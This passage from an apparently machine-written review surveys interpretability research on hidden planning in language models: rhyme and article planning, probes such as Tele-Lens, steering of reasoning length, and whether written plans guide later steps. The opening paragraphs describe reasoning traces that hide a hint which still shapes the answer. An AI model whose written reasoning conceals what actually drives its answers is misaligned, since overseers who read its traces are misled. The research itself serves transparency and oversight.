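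Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can work this way in real models, and that part of their effect passes through traces that never mention them. They also took traces that had failed the disclosure test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. The traces whose replacement changed the answer had failed on disclosure but passed on causal relevance. In most settings, though, most of the replaced traces failed both tests.

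Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two open models on questions with hints. They measured necessity by preventing the model from using its trace when it answered. The model that disclosed hints more often depended less on its trace by this measure. They concluded that the measure was unreliable, because they had expected disclosure and necessity to go together. But these are different properties, and a model could disclose hints more often while depending less on its trace.

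## Whether models choose a later word before writing towards it

Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for a hidden plan. The second line has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the last word of the first. A writer who thinks about the rhyme only at the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. It is safer to choose the word first and then write a line that leads to it. Researchers know where the rhyme will fall, so they can try to change the rhyming word and see whether the words before it change too.

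### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line. The model replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the last word to find one that rhymed and fit the subject of carrots.

To see how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers separated its activations into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept, such as rabbits or a certain sound. Working back from the last word, they found that important steps took place at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

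When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used the other candidate and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", without the word "like". This fits their finding that the "rabbit" features had promoted "like" through features for comparisons. The early representation therefore caused both the last word and some of the words leading up to it, which meets the two conditions for a hidden plan in the previous section.

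They also tested where in the prompt the plan was located. At each token, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced a line about the path of a lone white rabbit. Neither ending rhymes with "light", but both lines lead naturally to their last word, which would be unlikely if the injected word had affected only the end of the line.

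This is good evidence of planning in those poems. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have had to look for the same effect in other models.

### Swapping "fight" for "light"

Anthropic's researchers later found a similar case with a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which they introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

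The calculation begins with the vector at one layer, ℓ, and one token, t. The researchers work out how a tiny change to this vector would alter the network's final-layer vector at the same token and at every later token, t′. (Mathematicians call a table of such sensitivities a Jacobian.) In any single text the result depends heavily on the subject, so they average over many positions in a thousand texts:

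J_ℓ = average of (change in the final vector at t′ ÷ change in the layer-ℓ vector at t)

This gives one fixed table of numbers for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the table and then turn the result into word probabilities, as the network does with its own final vector:

lens reading = softmax(W × normalise(J_ℓ × h))

Normalising rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the ones this activation would tend to make the model produce in an average context.

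The lens assigns each word a direction in activation space, so researchers can also use it to edit an activation. They measure how much of the activation lies along the directions for "fight" and "light", swap the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged.

In the couplet test, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The planned word had therefore influenced the choice of a word before the rhyme.

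However, this is a single couplet, and the researchers give no success rate for couplets in general. They made the swap at every token, so the test does not show where the plan was. Adding "light" to the activations may also have made "morning" more likely without any planning, because "morning light" is a common phrase. The rewritten lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to explain that way. The lens covers only single-token words, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

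With a third tool, researchers can read a plan in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that such descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Like a probe's prediction, a description alone does not show that the model uses the information.

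### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Choosing an article before a noun requires a much shorter plan than writing a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen used this choice to study how planning changes with size in five open Qwen-3 models, which have from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models completed sentences like the one about the person who handles financial records.

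All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the correct article was "a", but only the largest did as well when it was "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and of the two in between, the larger did better. Always writing "a" is sensible for a model that cannot take the coming noun into account, because "a" is much more common than "an" in English.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the smaller models failed because they did not know which noun was coming. They used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", after which the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

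To see what the successful models did, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which also supplied the features in the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each layer, a block of artificial neurons performs the step that follows attention. These neurons are hard to interpret because one of them may respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the block by way of a long list of features:

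features = f(A × input + a)

predicted output = B × features + b

A, a, B and b are learned in training, and f is a fixed function. The training favours lists in which nearly every feature is zero for any given token, so the few nonzero features each tend to correspond to one concept. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

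They then calculate how much each active feature directly raises each later feature and the score of the token that the model writes. They draw the results as a feature circuit, a diagram in which points represent features and arrows represent their influence on one another. The calculation treats the model's attention to earlier tokens as fixed, so the diagram does not show why the model attended to those tokens.

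In the largest model's circuits, planning features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had chosen correctly, and it got "an" wrong more often. When they instead multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, it got "an" right far more often. The fivefold increase also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these already had the mechanism but often failed to activate it strongly enough. Boosting random features did not help. When the correct article was "a", neither change made much difference, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

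Hanna and Ameisen also considered whether association alone could explain the result, as it might for "morning" and "light". The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without a separate step for choosing an article. To test this, they repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. Zeroing the "accountant" features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so much of their influence passes through the features for choosing an article. Hanna and Ameisen think it is unlikely that the model instead treats "an accountant" as one long word, because the models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog", which is clearly not a single word.

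Maar and colleagues found signs of the same ability in all 23 open models they tested, starting at 1 billion parameters. They used 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", with one needing "an" and the other "a". For each pair, they averaged the model's activations at the question mark over questions about the first noun, did the same for the second, and took the difference. They then steered the model by adding 1.5 times this difference to the question mark's activations while the model answered a new question. Steering changed both the answers and how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before them.

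These results are compatible with the poor scores of the small Qwen models. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifts the choice of article, while Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model chooses the correct article without steering. A small model may have a link from the noun to the article that affects its choice under steering but has little effect otherwise.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

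To plan a couplet's rhyme from the start of the second line, a model must hold the plan for the whole line. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the largest Qwen model that Hanna and Ameisen studied continued with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its circuit suggests that it started this line with little information about how the line would end. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed the model's attention back to "stayed". This brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they made "laid" more likely.

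To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The larger models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with the largest model's normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed.

Those changes count as preparation only if they make the model more likely to produce the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the altered words had not helped.

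The researchers found some short plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word in, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended on how strongly the researchers steered.

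Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with ten groups of rhyming words. Steering at the last word of the first line made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

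Researchers tested whether models prepare for a rhyme by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. With the first line gone, only the rest of the second line could suggest the right sound. Every model produced a word with that sound more often than expected by chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

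They steered at the word that sets the rhyme, which makes the result harder to interpret. Altering the activations at "wing" would also change the rhyme of a model that uses "wing" only when it needs a last word, without choosing anything in advance. Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to that point and must be using the copy.

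Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 open models. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". While the model was completing one prompt, they replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other prompt. They counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word. Each figure below comes from 100 lines, with the activations replaced in every layer at once.

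| Model | Rhyme changed after replacement at the last word | Rhyme changed after replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing activations at the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30 of 62, just as replacements at the line break begin to work. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads, the units that bring information from one token to another, carry out most of this transfer from the last word to the line break. Intervening on the route through these five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer.

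For the other models, they suggest that the line break may contain rhyme information simply because attention gathers it there, without any later step using it. They repeated the comparison on the largest model of each family, using the steering technique of Maar and colleagues, and found the same pattern.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) extended the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next token. In one set-up, Gemma 2 2B had to write the last line of four-line poems. The injected word opened that line in 703 of 720 cases but did not change the rhyme. In a typical case, injecting "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the original poem.

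Because the transcoder might have missed the features that carry the plan, Jacopin also replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. The model adopted the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models.

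### Plans in computer code

Most of these experiments start at a point in the text where the researchers expect a plan. Nainani and colleagues wanted a procedure that could search for plans anywhere in a text. For each token the model writes, the procedure finds a set of features, usually 20,000 to 30,000, that can reproduce at least 60% of the model's original probability for that token. It keeps the features that also promote a later token. It then suppresses these features, lets the model continue, and applies the criteria from the previous section. If the features pass, it works backwards to find the earliest point at which they matter.

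The first test used the carrot couplet with Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the criteria at any point in the line. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so it appears to have improvised a couplet much like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku planned.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that it could solve, found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from zero. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma to make room for an instruction to sort by element 1. When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed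 its test.

Another task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing features for the upcoming "2" made it abandon the formula and write a recursive program that gives wrong answers.

This second case is less convincing. The earliest feature in the supposed plan was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The network had done very little computation by then, so that feature can hardly have represented a decision to use the formula. Nainani and colleagues also mention features that passed their tests even though only one of the ten tokens each promoted most was related to the task. Some of the 13 cases may therefore not be plans. The procedure could also miss real plans, since it does not count tokens already in the prompt.

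Training a model to follow instructions seems to improve its planning. Before this training, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the coding tasks on which the trained version improvises, but only 7 of the 13 on which the trained version plans. This comparison covers only 24 tasks, and the researchers picked ones that the trained version could solve, which puts the earlier version at a disadvantage. On the pyramid problem, the earlier version had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features was enough to make it write the correct formula. Maar and colleagues likewise found that models with instruction training generally scored higher on their measures of planning.

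### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan, while Ma and Rui conclude that only one of their 14 models has a planning site at the line break. Their observations were much the same. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. The studies differ mainly on whether an effect at the first line's rhyme word is evidence of a plan. An improvising model would show the same effect, so it is weak evidence unless the words leading up to the next rhyme also prepare for it.

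Maar and colleagues do disagree with Hanna and Ameisen about that preparation. Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, but their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model produced the last word, and this strong push towards the new rhyme may have hidden a modest contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test could detect even a small contribution.

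Hanna and Ameisen also ran a version without steering, which weakly suggested that the model prepares for the rhyme. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly every time from the original line, but only about 60% of the time from an altered one. They discount this result because they had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which inflates the score for the original lines.

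Maar and colleagues' test may detect the subject of a line as well as preparation for a rhyme. Many words ending in "-ight", such as "night", "light" and "bright", relate to light and darkness. Steering based on the average of lines ending in such words could move the whole second line towards that subject, and a line about darkness is more likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned a rhyme. The same could happen without steering if the second line stays on the subject of the first. Hanna and Ameisen selected features that represent sounds, which should reduce this problem.

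The results also conflict partly because the studies used different models. At the line break, the small models gave negative results whether the researchers injected features or replaced whole activations, so method alone cannot explain why their results differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Size alone cannot explain the conflict either, because Gemma2 9B shows the effect and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma's design or its training explains this difference.

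In Jacopin's experiments, the results also depended heavily on technical choices. Lindsey and colleagues did not publish how strongly they steered, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25 across set-ups. In one set-up, replacing a single injected feature with another raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its normal level to 33,860 times. The probability was still below 1%, because it had started close to zero.

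The method used to find features also matters. Lindsey and colleagues worked back from the word the model wrote, which can reveal features that act several tokens in advance. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a given word, and these tend to affect the next token.

Even counting rhymes can mislead. With "around" injected, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme seemed to rise from 21 to 38 out of 720. But many of these lines began with "around" and then repeated it or rhymed with it. When Jacopin excluded lines with the injected word anywhere before the end, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it.

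Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might be so uneven because different kinds of planning, such as preparing for "accountant" and preparing for a rhyme, use different mechanisms that are each hard for a network to learn. A model may acquire them only after it has run out of easier ways to reduce its errors. Ordinary training on text also does little to penalize poor planning. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so it can lose the reward because of a bad start. Hanna and Ameisen think that models trained this way, as reasoning models are, may face more pressure to plan.

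## How far ahead a model looks during long reasoning

The hidden plans in the previous section covered a noun, a short phrase or at most a line of verse, whereas a reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The trace would only transcribe the solution if the model's activations held all of it before the model started writing, but if they hold just the next few steps, the model has to write those steps to work out the rest.

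### Odd or even

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent tested this with a probe they call Tele-Lens, which Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* The probe takes the activation h at one token and one layer and turns it into a prediction about text the model has not yet written:

h′ = GeLU((h + e) × A) × B

prediction = softmax(h′ × L)

The probe learns A, B and e in training. In the larger of the two models tested, A reduces an activation from 5,120 numbers to 256, and B expands it again. GeLU is a fixed function that lets the probe detect more than simple sums. L is the model's own table for scoring tokens, and e indicates how many tokens ahead to look.

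Xu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the trace, and the final answer. For length, they replaced L with a layer that outputs a single number, and for the answer, they left out e.

The researchers used 12 tasks. Three need an explicit step-by-step procedure, five involve mathematics or logic, and four depend mostly on knowledge or reading. Each has a short list of possible answers for the probe to choose from. The researchers studied two models. The first was Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. They made the second by using reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model with no reasoning mode on these tasks. They treated the second model as an upper bound on planning, because a model that has practised a task should reason about it in a more settled way. Its traces averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for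 Qwen3-32B.

The clearest result comes from a task called Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a string. In one example, Qwen3-32B has to count the 7s in 71270777577717. Its running count is 8 after the thirteenth digit. The last digit is another 7, so the total is 9 and the answer is "odd". More than half the digits are 7s, and each one flips the answer, so a count that stops one digit short predicts the answer little better than a guess.

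The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the final answer. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Digits counted so far | Task-trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All but two | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| All but one | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.97 | 0.94 |

When one digit is left, the running count is already in the trace and the last digit is in the prompt, so one more step would give the answer. The probe still does no better than chance.

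A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something, and Tele-Lens could miss information spread over several tokens because it reads one token's activation at a time. But the models' answers support the same conclusion. Qwen3-32B was right on 46.8% of Parity problems without a reasoning trace, slightly worse than chance, and on 80.9% with one. If its activations had held the answer in a usable form, the model should have been able to give it straight away.

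Having a plan does not require knowing the final answer. Someone about to count the coins in a jar knows how to do it without knowing the total. The parity task shows that the model has not worked out the result in advance, but it leaves open whether the activations represent the method, which here is to go through the digits in order and then report the result.

### Rough answers to easy questions

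On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often identify the final answer within the first few tokens of the trace. One question is what trees are more likely to do in a drought, with options including "burn", "grow tall" and "covered in snow". One forward pass can retrieve the connection between droughts and fires because they occur together in a great deal of training text, whereas nothing in that text connects a new string of digits with "odd".

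Xu and colleagues call this early signal a "gist". On almost all tasks, the probe's early guesses were less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to respond without writing a trace, and much less accurate than its answers after writing one. The first comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, because a model that must answer at once uses its whole forward pass to produce the answer, whereas the probe reads activations from a model that is about to write an opening such as "Okay, let's see".

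The signal is still good enough to be useful. Xu and colleagues had the model skip the trace whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. (Whether a model that does write a trace has already committed itself to its early answer is the subject of a later section.)

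The probes for upcoming words were accurate only a short distance ahead. In the task-trained model, each of the next two tokens was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time, and accuracy then declined with distance. It declined more slowly on tasks like Parity, where the trace repeats a fixed format. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. Some of the decline with distance is unavoidable, because token sampling is partly random and a model could have determined a step but not its wording.

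### Predicting the whole response from the prompt

Dong and colleagues used probes to predict six properties of a response before the model had written any of it. They concluded that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. The probes also beat chance on questions from a different dataset, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. However, the researchers mostly studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that write short answers and have no reasoning training.

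For two of the properties, the animal in a story and whether an answer would be correct, Dong and colleagues also applied their probes partway through the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. A simpler possibility is that the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing, since they trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt.

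They acknowledge that they did not test whether the information influences the response. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the activations in their test, the story's animal usually stayed the same. The replacement worked better in Llama-3 8B, the only model that both groups tested, so the information may have some influence on the response in that model.

A probe may also be predicting something that a reader could predict from the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by comparing probes with predictors that were given only the text. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories, with any reasoning mode switched off. Another model then marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. At the end of each event, a probe predicted the labels of later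 events.

In all four models, the probes predicted these labels better than base rates did, up to at least four events ahead. But they clearly outperformed predictors trained on numerical summaries of the story so far only for the next event. For later events, the activations had no demonstrable advantage over the text. The models might still have planned those events, since a plan can also show in the text, but the probes' success is poor evidence that they did.

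Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by pushing the models' activations along the direction that predicted a change between characters. In OLMo, strong pushes altered the share of such events as intended but made the writing somewhat worse. The same method failed in Gemma, although Gemma's activations had given the most accurate predictions.

### A setting for the length of the trace

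The best evidence that something about a long trace is fixed in advance concerns its length. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions in five levels of difficulty. They recorded activations at the marker that opens the trace, before the model had written any reasoning. A linear probe on these activations predicted the number of tokens in the trace, and its predictions correlated with the actual lengths at above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

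To find out what the probe was detecting, they compared the average activation at each level of difficulty with the average at the easiest level:

r(level) = average activation at that level − average activation at level 1

This gave four differences, one for each of levels 2 to 5. They pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical), and grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model wrote.

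Sheng and colleagues then averaged the four differences and added a small multiple of the result to the model's activations. A negative multiple shortened the trace and generally lowered accuracy, but did not change the length of the answer that followed. A moderate positive multiple lengthened the trace and sometimes raised accuracy. Scores on a 2024 mathematics competition rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, but gains on two other tests were below one point. Much of the effect came through changes in the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. A positive multiple made this marker less likely at each step, so the model kept writing.

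This intervention seems to reveal a setting for how readily the model stops. The model could have such a setting without any information about what the trace will contain, just as a student can see that an exam question will take an hour without knowing how to solve it.

Xu and colleagues were less successful at predicting the length of the reasoning trace. On most of their tasks, the early activations gave unreliable estimates, even in the task-trained model. Parity was one of two exceptions, because a longer string takes longer to count and the string's length is available from the input. They contrast this with the Cycle task, in which the model is given a list of one-way links between points and must determine whether a path leads from one point to another. The trace length then depends on the path length, which the model can't determine without following the path, and the probe could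 not predict it.

The same reasoning may explain the high correlations on MATH. If hard problems look hard, a model can estimate the length of its trace from how hard the question looks, and the estimate will fail when the question is harder or easier than it looks. Sheng and colleagues' direction would then represent apparent difficulty, which affects when the model stops. They also worked mainly with models built on Qwen and note that other families might behave differently.

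### When the task rewards looking further

Small models trained from scratch make it possible to vary the task and see whether the planning horizon changes with it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, did this with models the size of the smallest GPT-3. They avoided probes, because a probe can do some of the work itself and so exaggerate what the activations contain. Instead, they trained a network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, and measured how much one code reveals about another:

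I(X; Y) = sum over all pairs (x, y) of p(x, y) × log[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here X is the code for the activations over the prompt, and Y is the code for the final-layer activation that produces a later token. The result, called mutual information, is zero if knowing X doesn't help predict Y. The researchers used it only to compare positions within a task, because its absolute size depends on the compression.

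One task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what may come next. By the tenth token after the first, mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. The other was to find a path through a network of numbered points, given a list of links and a fixed start and goal. Mutual information did not fall steadily in this task. On short paths with two points to fill in, the prompt activations contained more information about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think the model may work backwards from the goal.

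Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points. When a model had produced one correct path, the researchers checked whether its prompt activations also held information about the other. On short paths, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, with four points to fill in, the ratio was 1.45, and the model found a correct path 60% of the time, compared with 92% on short paths.

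The researchers describe this as awareness of alternatives, but the model may not be comparing the two paths and choosing between them. A computation that works backwards from the goal would also pick up points on both correct paths. They also did not intervene to test whether the information affects the output.

They also trained versions of the models to predict several tokens at once, which might be expected to encourage planning, but found no consistent difference in the horizon. The horizon depended more on the demands of the task.

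Xu and colleagues found a short horizon on Cycle, which is also about paths, but the trace in one of their examples follows 31 links. The paths here have only two or four missing points, and a trained network can find many of these paths in one pass. The two studies agree if a model can represent the end of a solution in advance only when it can compute the whole solution before it starts writing. This condition would follow from the argument about the limited number of layers.

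### False first steps

Another explanation for short horizons is that models do plan, but then revise the plan as they write. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from the fact that prompts written by people differ subtly from the text a model itself tends to produce. They describe the model's choice among possible continuations with Bayes' rule:

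P(continuation | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | continuation) × P(continuation)

The last term is the model's general expectation for tasks of this kind. When the prompt is unfamiliar, many continuations fit it about equally well, so this expectation dominates and can mislead the model. As the model writes, the text becomes more like its usual output, and the plan shifts and then stabilises. A plan read from early activations would therefore be a poor guide to later text.

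In their first experiment, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. They used the models' activations at each comma to predict a number eight tokens later, about three guesses ahead. The predictions improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of firmer planning, but repetition could also explain it. They chose random guesses so that one number would not determine the next. However, their software always picked the most likely token, which often leads models into repetitive patterns. If the lists became repetitive, the later numbers would be easy to predict without any plan, just as 14 is easy to predict from the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6.

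In the second experiment, which had a correct answer to compare with, the models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2, and later numbers moved back towards the correct range. The researchers then asked each model to continue a list of only its own earlier numbers, and Llama's first number averaged 9.4. This supports their account, but the improvement did not appear for every average they tried, and in Qwen the differences between the two conditions were too small to distinguish from chance.

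Revision of this kind could explain why early activations predict a story or a list poorly, but it does not fit Parity well. If the plan became more definite as the model wrote, the probe's accuracy should have risen gradually during the count. It stayed at chance until the last digit, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer before then.

### What is settled before the writing starts

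Researchers can read some properties early, mostly those that a model can estimate in a single pass over the question. The evidence is strongest for difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that activations recorded before a model writes anything predict whether it will succeed, and that the difficulty they reflect differs from how hard people find the problem. When models reasoned at greater length, trace length followed human difficulty more closely, and longer traces succeeded less often. A model may therefore write a long trace for a problem that people find hard, even if its activations suggest it will probably solve it.

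The initial activations affect how soon the model tends to stop, so the length of the reasoning is settled at the start in a loose sense. Length can also be estimated from the activations after the model has begun to write. *DyCon* (2026) found information about the remaining length at the first break in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning. The general subject and the likely kind of answer can often be read from the start too, but there is weaker evidence that models use this information, and the text alone may reveal as much.

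Models seem to work out the steps of their reasoning as they write. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) sampled many continuations from successive points in a trace and found that models are often uncertain at first and settle on a course of action along the way. At intermediate points, the activations carried information about how likely each course was. When a model cannot solve a problem in one pass, its early activations may not contain a complete solution, and it would have to develop any plan for the later steps while working through the earlier ones.

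## Whether the plans a model writes steer what follows

If a model works out most of its steps while writing, a sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal first" may direct the steps that follow. It could also be a habit learned from human text that affects the answer no more than "okay" or "hmm" does.

### Where written plans come from

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to reconsider its work in writing, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that a model benefits much more from this training if it already has such habits. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at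 first, but after identical training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test whether this was why Qwen improved more, they first trained Llama on a few Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, even when all the example solutions were wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help.

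Setting subgoals is the habit closest to writing a plan. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards, perhaps because Countdown suits trial and error. Late in its training, Qwen stopped commenting on failed attempts and just tried one combination after another. Llama did keep setting subgoals when the examples had paired that habit only with backtracking.

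Longer mathematics problems give a different picture. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, divided the tokens in traces into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which include everything else. To find the planning phrases, they grouped three- to five-word sequences by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They then tracked how varied these phrases were during training:

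variety = −sum over phrases g of p(g) × log p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of all planning phrases that are of kind g. In the first phase of training, the models mainly became more certain about execution tokens. Later, the variety of planning phrases rose along with accuracy and trace length. Stronger models had little or no first phase. Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers a layer of strategy that the model had already learned from human-written solutions. They also report better results from a training method that concentrates on planning tokens.

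The rise in variety is only a correlation, and the method for finding plans is crude. It counts "but the problem mentions that" as planning because the phrase is common, and it would miss an unusual plan that fits only one problem. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can use a wider range of planning phrases while setting fewer subgoals. Both studies support the idea that the training mostly builds on existing habits, but neither rules out that the much longer training AI companies can afford could make a very rare habit common.

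### What changes when a sentence changes

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of single sentences in the traces of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. One question was how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model first planned to count the digits and multiply by four, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. This gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

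The model expressed doubt about its result, then wrote a second plan to calculate the number's decimal value first. It got 419,430, which needs 19 bits because it lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288). It noted the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the conversion, and suggested that leading zeros might explain the difference.

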